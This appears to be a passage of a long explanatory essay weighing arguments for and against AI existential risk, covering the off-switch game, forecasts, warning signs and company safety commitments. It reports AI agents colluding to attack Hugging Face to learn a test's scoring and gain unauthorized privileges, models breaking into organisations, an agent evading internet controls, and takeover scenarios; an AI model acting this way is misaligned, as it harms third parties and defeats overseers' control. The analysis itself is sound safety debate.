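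*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives dates, so people will be able to check its forecasts, unlike a claim that doom will come eventually. In its darker ending, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The psychologist Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, makes fun of the scenario, pointing out that 2027, which its authors had called the most likely year, was only six weeks away. He also notes that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

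### Pinker and Alexander

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote that scenario. On 20 September 2026 he challenged Pinker to a public debate because he thought Pinker had spent years insulting people who worry about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks debates with an audience vote reward clever insults rather than the truth. He denied insulting Alexander but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied with his own open letter, calling Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable and then going through Pinker's arguments.

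Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity have ranged from one in five to one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins's satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). In 2023 he complained more specifically that people who fear AI lay out a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023).

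It is reasonable to doubt an argument with many steps, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. The argument described earlier has four, from a wrong objective to a system that its makers cannot stop. If each step has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, which is within Alexander's range. If the steps are equally likely, each has to be below about 32% for the total to fall below 1%. These numbers are invented, and other routes to disaster may raise the total. But a doubter who works through the steps has to say which step is weak, and other people can then argue about that step.

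Pinker has also changed his views in response to evidence. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on his letter, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, though he expects careful engineering to deal with them. His doubt is therefore reasoned, even though the word "preposterous" is dismissive.

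### "Intelligence is not one quantity"

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made this argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017):

1. Intelligence is a collection of different abilities, and no mind leads in all of them. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns.
2. "Smarter than humans" would make sense only if intelligence were a single quantity.
3. So the idea of a superintelligence makes no sense, and nobody needs to fear one.

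Pinker's version is more careful. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is clearly more intelligent than GPT-3, however philosophers define the word. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He also cites *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues that "proves" no machine can be larger than a person. Size isn't a single quantity either, since a snake can be longer than a person but not as tall, but we can still say that a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

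The two men had argued about this before. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, recalls that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were more impressed by its blunders, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 was able to add the trophies correctly.

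This record is a good reason to trust Alexander's forecasts of capability over Pinker's, but it doesn't settle how far capabilities will improve. Alexander concedes that improvement will level off eventually and says nobody has a good reason to expect it to do so just short of human ability. That is fair, though nobody has shown that it will level off far above human ability either.

Kelly's conclusion does not follow even if his premise is true. To be dangerous, a system would only need to be better than people at the skills that matter in a conflict, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Pinker's point about observation and experiment is harder to answer because it concerns what intelligence can achieve, not whether the word has a meaning.

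### "Machines have no drive to dominate"

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people and other animals want to dominate because evolution favored the ones that did. They concluded that AI, which did not evolve through a struggle to survive, will not want to dominate anyone unless its makers give it that desire, and that its makers have no reason to do so.

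The premise about evolution may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because instrumental convergence would lead a system to seek power as a means, whether or not it enjoyed having it. Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* accused Pinker of missing this when he made fun of the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". In the Hugging Face attack, the agents gained privileges that nobody had given them because those privileges helped them towards a better score. Although the attack is poor evidence about world domination, it is decent evidence that a system can seek access without being built to value it for its own sake.

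The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares are too quick to set aside the question of whether machines can want things. When asked whether the chess program Stockfish wants to win, they answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." They are right about chess, since Stockfish will take an opponent's queen whether or not it wants anything. But Stockfish's goal exists only on the board, so it has never tried to stop anyone from closing the program. Predicting a takeover means assuming that a system will keep the same goal over months and in situations its makers never planned for. Consciousness may not matter here, but the stability of goals does, and it gives doubters their best case. Pinker makes a related complaint about the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips. He objects to the assumption that a very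 intelligent system would pursue one goal obsessively.

### "We can switch them off"

The argument is that every AI runs on hardware that people own, and people can cut the power, so no AI can do lasting harm against their will.

A switch helps only if people know when to use it and the system does not stop them. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell worked out when a machine has a reason to leave the switch alone. Suppose a machine is considering an action worth *u* to its owner. The owner knows the value of *u*, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. If the machine acts without asking, the expected value is E[*u*]. If it lets the owner decide, the owner will allow the action when *u* is positive and switch the machine off when *u* is negative, so the expected value is E[max(*u*, 0)], which is never less than E[*u*].

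Suppose the machine sees a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. Letting the owner decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6, because the owner would block the action if it were bad, so the machine does better by waiting. But if the machine is certain that the action is worth +10, both choices are worth 10 and it gains nothing by waiting. If it also thinks the owner might make a mistake, it does better by getting around the switch. So people can count on the switch if they have built a machine that is unsure what they want and aims to get it right, which safety researchers are still trying to do.

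People also have to notice a problem before they can contain it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The optimists are right that people still had control, because OpenAI could then act to contain the agents, but it took OpenAI a week to learn that it needed to.

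### "Physical limits will stop any takeover"

Robbins reports that Pinker sees AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard against an apocalypse. Narayanan thinks markets provide the safeguard, because somebody has to pay for every data centre and competition among many AIs prevents any one of them from taking control of the future. He compares the doom scenario to a perpetual motion machine. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, adds that intelligence may bring diminishing returns. For example, a mind a thousand times better than a biologist's would still have to wait for cells to grow.

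Together these points make a sudden takeover by an AI in a single data centre very unlikely, at least while people run the factories and power stations. They are weaker against a gradual takeover. The AI in *AI 2027* gains power without seizing the economy. It behaves well and cures most diseases, the stock market soars, and it kills people only after it has covered the land with its own factories and solar panels. Alexander expects people to hand over power in this way. In *AI #197* (December 2026), thezvi wrote that many people had come to see how strong the pressure for such a handover would be once a superintelligence existed. Whether people would notice in time to stop is a separate question.

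These limits also do little against deliberate misuse. A terrorist who uses AI to design a disease is already in the physical world and doesn't need the AI to take over anything.

### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tries to refute the case for existential risk by checking each step of it against the record up to November 2025. He finds no system that kept improving itself without human help, no strategic awareness, and no dangerous fault that engineers could not reduce. Humans devised every major design advance between 2023 and 2025. Research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the best models' yearly gains on the MMLU general knowledge exam fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

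His figures are weaker evidence than he thinks. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, and by 2024 the leading models were already close to 90%, so they could not have gained another 16 points whatever their ability. His graph of smooth progress also fails to show that AI has not begun to speed itself up. He calculated the "observed" line by applying a formula to the growth in computing power, and because the formula assumes that more computing power brings smooth, predictable gains, the line would have been smooth even if real models had started to improve much faster.

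Sixty years without an intelligence explosion should count against Good's theory only to the extent that it predicted one in that time. Good expected an explosion only after machines became better than people at designing machines. Nobody had such a machine in 1985 or 2015, so believers and doubters would both have predicted no explosion in those years.

El Louadi makes the more interesting point that language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which he sees as excessive deference and the opposite of a cold pursuit of power. That is true, but a model that agrees with a mistaken user is optimizing for approval at the expense of the truth. This looks like a mild case of the wrong-goal problem that worried Wiener.

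Still, he addresses each step of the argument and names events that would count against his view. METR found that AI now speeds up Anthropic's work, so one of those events is closer than it was when he wrote. Human researchers remain in control, so the speedup isn't the self-improvement he had in mind, but by his own standard it should make him less confident.

### What AI researchers believe and what they have read

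Field wanted to know why experts disagree so much. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The 111 who took part rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and reported how well they knew various technical terms.

The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those in the second saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. For some of the statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed.

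| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |

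The share of people who thought researchers should be concerned and the share who thought general intelligence was too far off to worry about add up to 119%. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% held both views. These views may be consistent, since a researcher could worry about engineered diseases without expecting general intelligence soon.

Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. The figure was 33% for the alignment problem and 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising systems too capable for people to check directly. In Field's table, 37% knew at least a little about instrumental convergence, so if the table is right, his abstract is wrong to say that only 21% had heard of it. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

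The survey can't show that doubters would worry if they read more. People who already fear AI are more likely to study AI safety, and they learn its terms when they do. The sample also included very few safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. Their average ratings are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven people answered. The response rate was about 10%, so those who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject.

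Even a perfect sample would not show who is right. Someone can understand an argument without knowing its name, and LeCun rejects instrumental convergence after years of arguing about it. Safety researchers also knew slightly less about some standard machine learning methods. But the survey does suggest that many experts doubt the risk without having encountered the main argument for it, which makes the number of doubters less informative. Shared reading does the same to the number of experts who warn of the risk. For the spread of opinion, Field points to the much larger AI Impacts survey, in which roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

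### David Sacks and the model that disappointed

In August 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser, declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong and gave reasons. In a post on X, he attacked the prediction that one leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. He wrote that the top models instead had similar scores and companies kept overtaking each other, but added that this could change. He was open to evidence, but he claimed more than his own evidence could support.

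GPT-5 was a modest step. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, which Alexander likens to an IQ score for AI. The best score rose from about 142 in December 2024, for OpenAI's o1, to 150 for GPT-5 eight months later. That is about 12 points a year, a little below the trend of 15 that Epoch gives for that time. The slower pace was a good reason to doubt the fastest forecasts, including *AI 2027*, but it hardly weakened Russell's argument, which isn't about timing.

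By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 on the same index, a rise of about 16 points a year. In November, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Together with METR's finding at Anthropic, these results show that GPT-5 was not the start of a long stall.

Anyone who became less worried because GPT-5 disappointed should have become more worried when later models did not, just as a clean test must lower an estimate of risk if a bad one would raise it. But both changes should be limited, because capability is only one step in the argument. Better scores make it more likely that AI will one day be far more capable than its makers. They don't show that such a system would have the wrong goals or resist correction, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just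 as impressive from a machine that did exactly what people asked.

Part of what Sacks wrote has also held up, since by Amodei's account no leading American company is far ahead of the others.

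## When preparation has to begin

Russell's argument about fixed objectives doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives, so it can't be used to decide when to start work on protection. In 2019 he argued separately that the right time to start depends on when the harm could come and how long it takes to develop protection and put it in place. If a danger is thirty years away, there is plenty of time to spare if protection takes five years, but none if it takes thirty. In 2023 he told TIME that the important question was whether general-purpose AI would arrive before a way to make it safe, and that AI now seemed much more likely to come first.

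Few people dispute the rule. The disagreement is about how soon the harm could come, how long protection would take, and whether anyone can do useful work on protection before seeing the danger.

### Mars, an asteroid and a message from space

Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is mostly about whether early work can be useful. Settlers would notice overpopulation long before it became a crisis, because they could keep track of their numbers. They would also understand Martian cities far better than anyone on Earth does today. If the danger from AI grows as slowly as a population and is as easy to see, people today can safely leave it to successors who will know more.

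Russell objects that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thinks a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race there without considering what anyone would breathe, eat or drink. This is a good reply to the suggestion that the danger is fanciful, but it does less to answer Ng's complaint, reported by Splinter, that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Everybody knows that settlers would need air, but in 2015 nobody could say as confidently what people would need to survive a superintelligence. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan for aligning one, which suggests that the problem is still open.

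Russell thinks that if an asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, people would start on a defence at once, because they could not know in advance how long it would take to build. By contrast, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, would give superintelligence the same modest priority that asteroids get now. Large asteroids have hit Earth before, but the world spends little on deflecting the next one because a strike is unlikely and other problems are more pressing.

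Both can be right about asteroids, because astronomers have spotted Russell's but not the other one. AI doesn't fit either case well. Companies are working hard to build very capable systems, so the danger is less remote than an asteroid nobody has seen. But while astronomers could calculate when an asteroid with a known orbit would arrive and whether it would do harm, no one can do the same for such a system. When nobody has found the asteroid yet, the sensible first step is to get a telescope. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably research on how to tell whether a system is dangerous.

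In *Human Compatible*, Russell turned the alien message of 2014 into an email saying that the aliens will arrive in 30 to 50 years, which gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) draws a practical test from Russell's 2014 comparison: anyone who proposes to wait should have a schedule of what people ought to do and how many years before the landing they ought to start, and without one is just putting the work off. That is a fair demand, though it also applies to anyone who wants to start now.

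Comparing superintelligence to aliens who send a message saying when they will arrive makes the danger look more certain than it is, since nobody has announced a date for superintelligence. The comparison also obscures the fact that people are building the AI and, unlike with the aliens, could delay its arrival if protections weren't ready, though delay would have drawbacks too.

### Starting now or in ten years

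Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous kind of AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 5 to 45 years from now, and that protection against it takes 15 years to develop. If people start now, they finish in year 15 and are late if the AI arrives between years 5 and 15, which is 10 of the 40 possible years, or a 25% chance. If they wait ten years before starting, they finish in year 25, and the chance of being late rises to 20 of the 40 years, or 50%.

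More generally, if people start in year *s* and the work takes *L* years, the chance of being late is (*s* + *L* − 5)/40, as long as they finish between years 5 and 45. Each year of delay therefore adds 2.5 percentage points to that chance.

But people who wait also learn, and may work faster when they start. Suppose they learn enough from ten years of AI progress to finish the work in eight. They are then ready in year 18, and the chance of being late is 13/40, or 32.5%, compared with 50% if they learn nothing while waiting and 25% if they start now. Waiting is as safe as starting now only if the work then takes five years or less, so each year of waiting has to save at least a year of work.

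The example assumes that people who start now choose the right problem. Suppose they have only an even chance of doing so, and that those who choose wrongly find out in year ten and start again, needing the same 8 years as people who waited. The overall chance of being late for people who start now is then 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 32.5%, or about 29%, slightly lower than the 32.5% if everyone had waited. Those who choose wrongly are no later than if they had waited, but they lose the money and effort they spent on the first attempt.

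So even if early work will probably fail, Ng's side still has to show that the same money and effort would do more good later or elsewhere, or that failed work does harm, for instance by leaving behind a bad law that is hard to repeal.

### Which work to do first

Toby Ord argued for doing some of the work later in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group. The further away a danger is, he wrote, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how best to tackle it. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that new laws would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. For this reason, he argued, an hour of work is worth more the later it is done, other things being equal.

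Ord gave four reasons for doing some work early. People heading in the wrong direction lose less if they correct course early. A person or organisation that acquires a skill or political influence early has longer to use it. Early work can also bring in more workers, and Ord thought that an hour of recruiting might well yield a hundred hours of work later. Lastly, some projects have what he called serial depth, meaning that each stage has to be finished before the next can start, like the storeys of a skyscraper. If research has many such stages, hiring more people near the end will not make up for a late start.

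He concluded that the next decade should go mainly to building up people, money and influence, with most research on specific dangers coming afterwards. He thought specific research might be less than a tenth as valuable if done immediately as it would be later, while work on growth or direction might be ten times as valuable if done early. He made an exception for research that would show whether the risk was credible or persuade academics to take it seriously. His advice assumed there was plenty of time. In the survey he relied on, 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI.

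Ord was partly right about nearsightedness. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so anyone devising safeguards for the best systems of 2014 was working on machines that few people use now. But some early research remained useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. Five years later OpenAI used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. The researchers had not needed to foresee chatbots, because they were working on the general problem of teaching a machine a goal that nobody can write down, which Wiener had described in 1960.

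Ord was least sure about serial depth, and the business examples he knew suggested that it called for a head start of only a couple of years. Laws and treaties may need much longer. The European Commission proposed an AI Act in 2021, and the law took more than three years to enter into force. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord gave an example of a treaty problem from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their fleets of nuclear bombers, but each had to be sure that the other had done it. Eventually somebody thought of sawing the planes in half and dragging the pieces apart, so that the other side could see the result from the air. Ord thinks people find such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time, and he complains that many who call an AI treaty impossible to verify have thought about it for less than a day.

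Starting early seems more sensible for institutions than for technical fixes. A safeguard for a particular model may be useless once the model's design changes, but trained inspectors can learn to examine a new one.

### How far the forecasts diverge

Applying the lead-time rule requires some idea of when dangerous AI could arrive, and forecasters disagree widely about that. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) collects several forecasts and adds his own.

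| Forecaster | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
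| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

The forecasts differ partly because they describe different events. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre would almost certainly arrive by 2030, while Ng has spoken of hundreds or thousands of years. In the largest surveys of AI researchers, individual answers vary widely, and even the combined forecast has plausible dates ranging from years to centuries away.

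Answers also depend on the wording of the question. Yudkowsky cites an earlier survey of 352 researchers in which some estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers implied a 50% chance within 44 years. Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation*, which is nearly the same event, and their combined answers implied a 50% chance within 121 years. A reader of his essay suggested that the second group gave later dates because they had just answered questions about easier jobs and wanted to be consistent. That may well be true, but people with firm views about the date would not have been so easy to sway.

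Each forecaster is also very unsure. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely single year, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. He gives an 80% chance that the date falls between 2027 and some time after 2050. Ord's 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. Ord thinks a sensible official who heard either of them explain this would conclude that the forecasters had no idea when it would happen, and he thinks that would be a better summary than "in four years".

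Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029. He gives a further 35% to the next term and 13% to the one after. If he is right, protections completed in January 2029 have a 28% chance of being too late, and those completed in January 2033 have a 63% chance. On Ord's dates, a project that started in 2026 and took 12 years would have about an even chance of finishing in time.

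Forecasters now expect general AI sooner than they did when Ng made his comparison. Within five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about 5. Ord credits the policy researcher Helen Toner with observing that "long timelines" used to mean no sign of such AI for at least 30 years, and now often means 10 or 20. If protection takes 15 years, even someone who agrees with Erdil's date of 2045 has a reason to start soon.

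People tend to respond to this uncertainty in two ways that Ord considers mistakes. Some choose whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider it credible that there will be no eruption. Others wait for the uncertainty to go away, but Ord expects it to last until shortly before the event, when only crude and hurried measures will be left.

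He would prepare for transformative AI arriving either early or late. He thinks governments should do more in case it arrives soon, when they will be least ready. But people who already work on AI risk may be focusing too much on an early date and neglecting slow projects such as founding a research field or training students. He had once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he sees only a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

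A commenter on Ord's essay thinks most people should still concentrate on early dates. The commenter puts the chance that AI research will be fully automatic within two and a half years at perhaps 25%, and thinks this case is riskier and has fewer people working on it. The commenter also thinks work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at later dates is less often useful if AI comes early. These are good reasons for someone deciding what to do next, but they are weaker as advice to everybody, because if everyone works on projects that produce results within two years, no one will have built the slower institutions if AI takes fifteen. Ord told Wiblin that people should specialise, some preparing for early dates and some for late ones. He gave 2038 as his median, though he said he could not rule out nine months.

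### Waiting for a sign

Someone who accepts all this might still prefer to wait for a sign that the danger is near. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, argued for this in 2020. He called such signs canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air. He expected them to appear well before human-level AI, leaving ample time to design off-switches and agree on limits. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that his conclusion depends heavily on having that much time.

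A warning sign helps only if there is enough time to finish the remaining work before the harm occurs. In the invented example, a sign that appeared 8 years before the harm would be too late for people who had done nothing, because they would need 15 years, but just in time for people who had only 8 years of work left. So someone who plans to rely on warning signs has a reason to reduce the remaining work before they appear.

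Richards and colleagues give a fuller version of the argument, based on how extinctions happen. One species wipes out another, they write, by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment. They argue that AI cannot currently do any of these. People supply its electricity and chips, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive until machines could run the mines, factories and power stations. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and each step towards a fully automated economy would give people a chance to stop, as would any government's decision to put an AI in charge of weapons of mass destruction. They conclude that "we will know in advance" if the danger starts to become credible.

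Swoboda and colleagues set this out as a formal argument:

1. An AI that threatened humanity would first have to pass several checkpoints.
2. These include people building a superintelligence, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to switch it off.
3. At each checkpoint people have an opportunity to intervene.
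4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions along the way.

They find the later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligence might not wait for anyone to give it money or access to weapons. It could earn money by trading, deceive people into helping it, and break into military networks. It could also copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply is strong if such a system appears suddenly, but it assumes that great intelligence would provide all these abilities. Richards and colleagues have a stronger argument about factories, because nobody can copy a factory over the internet.

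The first checkpoint is the decision whether to build the system at all. Pinker thinks this checkpoint is enough, and his advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". That advice works only if people recognise such a system before they finish it and everyone able to build it agrees not to. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either condition will be met. AI models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and tools for explaining what happens inside a model can give plausible but false answers. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined.

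Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He later came to see AI as an existential risk, though mainly because of what malicious people could do with it. The checkpoints argument is of little use against that danger, because its first clear sign might be an outbreak.

Richards and colleagues do not want research on extinction to stop, and they support work on AI that manipulates people, so they disagree with Russell about how much to do now. If they are right about the checkpoints, the world can delay most of its spending until it reaches one.

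### An alarm that everyone would accept

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no sign would settle the matter in time. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes this fear, even though most alarms are false, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

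In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many warning signs but none that would make people agree it was time to act. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people closest to a breakthrough can be so wrong about its timing, others have little hope of doing better. AI researchers also judge how far away advanced AI is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard, even though new tools soon make last year's achievements easy.

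These examples are striking partly because Yudkowsky chose technologies that arrived sooner than their inventors expected. Physicists, by contrast, have hoped since the 1950s to have fusion power within a few decades. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right, but he argues that a wrong forecast can feel the same as a right one to the person making it.

A reader of his essay explained this with a 20-sided die. Someone rolling it until a 1 comes up can always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. If dangerous AI had the same 1 in 20 chance of arriving each year, the average wait would stay at 20 years until the day it came. A 15-year project would have about a 54% chance of finishing too late (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Forecasters who correctly gave the average would never provide a warning.

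Yudkowsky predicted that people would go on arguing about every sign short of general intelligence itself, and so far they have. He thought one sign sceptics would wait for was a machine that seemed clever in conversation. Language models now seem clever to many people, and in February 2026 *Nature* published a piece arguing that the best of them already count as general intelligence. Ord sets the bar a little higher but finds the question debatable.

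He also thought that a society which ignored a danger thirty years away would probably keep ignoring it when an uncertain sign suggested it was five years away. That has turned out to be too pessimistic. After ChatGPT appeared and tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, governments became more willing to listen, and Russell told TIME that "humanity returned to the office". This happened without agreement on how near the danger was, so people can evidently act on an uncertain sign if enough respected colleagues act first.

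### Deciding in advance what would count

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written for governments by experts from many countries, calls this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI can advance faster than researchers can gather evidence about its dangers. If governments act on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared, or the danger may have grown too great to control. The dilemma alone doesn't favour either side, because someone who thinks early rules are costly and easy to get wrong can accept it and still prefer to wait.

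One way to ease it is to agree beforehand on what to do if a certain sign appears. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, and suggested choosing some advance in AI, even a slightly arbitrary one, and training people to react to it. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a more careful way to choose, which is to ask experts which advances might lead to transformative AI and have them work out together how those advances depend on one another. An advance that many others depend on would make a good warning sign. The experts may still miss the right advances, but they will have named some before they have a reason to explain them away.

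AI companies have made promises of this kind. A company names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to an amateur who wants to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the company promises to have certain safeguards ready before going further, and to stop if they aren't ready. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds.

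These conditional commitments are attractive because people can agree to them without agreeing on when the capability will arrive. A sceptic who believes it is fifty years away should expect the commitment to require nothing of the company for fifty years, while someone who expects it next year can expect protection next year. The company still has to do some work early, because it must prepare the safeguards before it knows when it will need them.

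Tests rarely give a clear answer when a model is near a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, though it had not confirmed this. This was a sensible response to uncertain evidence, and Anthropic could do this because the safeguards were ready and did not prevent the release.

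A promise to stop is harder to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relied instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

People who distrust the companies can reasonably say that Anthropic gave up the promise just as keeping it was becoming likely to put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's sympathisers can reply that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, less careful companies will build the leading models. Both may be right, in which case a single company's promise is weakest in exactly the situation it was made for. Competitors who sign a conditional commitment each need some assurance that the others will keep it too, which probably means a law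 or an agreement that outsiders can check.

### The signs and pauses of 2026

People who favour waiting had said that a visible failure that did little damage would come first, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fitted that description. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It found that about 700 of them had joined the attack, and thought they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored. The incident showed that current models can break rules together on a large scale without being asked.

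OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around the controls on its internet access during training, and the company paused most work on its most capable models. According to the Wall Street Journal, it then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits testers had set. Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

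Someone who accepts the checkpoints argument would say the system worked. The fault appeared in a model too weak to do great harm, people noticed, and companies stopped to fix it. They did so even though they lost time to their rivals, which Swoboda and colleagues had given little reason to expect. Ng's description of the attack as a set of engineering problems fits this reading.

People who want earlier action can point to other facts. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Less than a month after OpenAI resumed its largest training run, another agent escaped its controls. The companies chose when to stop and for how long, and no law required them to stop. The attack helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown but did not persuade Ng or Trump, and it did not produce the agreement that Yudkowsky had said would never come.

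Both readings are defensible, but the second better accounts for how much the response depended on earlier preparation. METR could investigate within weeks because people had spent years building an organisation that knew how to test AI agents. If they had waited until the first serious incident to found it, OpenAI would have had to find other investigators or examine itself.

The pauses also lasted weeks or months, long enough to repair a test network but probably not to write a treaty. If Amodei was right that a far more damaging attack could follow within 6 to 12 months, the July attack left time only for protections that people could finish within a year. Better isolation for test systems may well be ready by then, but a method for aligning a superintelligence probably won't be.

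## What a small chance of catastrophe is worth preventing

Finishing protections before the next warning sign costs money, and some of it will be spent on dangers that never arrive. Governments routinely make this kind of choice. They pay for crash barriers that most drivers will never hit, and they decide how many to build by putting a price on preventing a death. Economists have applied the same method to AI. The calculation can be limited to people alive today, so it need not depend on how much future generations matter.

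### The price of a 1% risk

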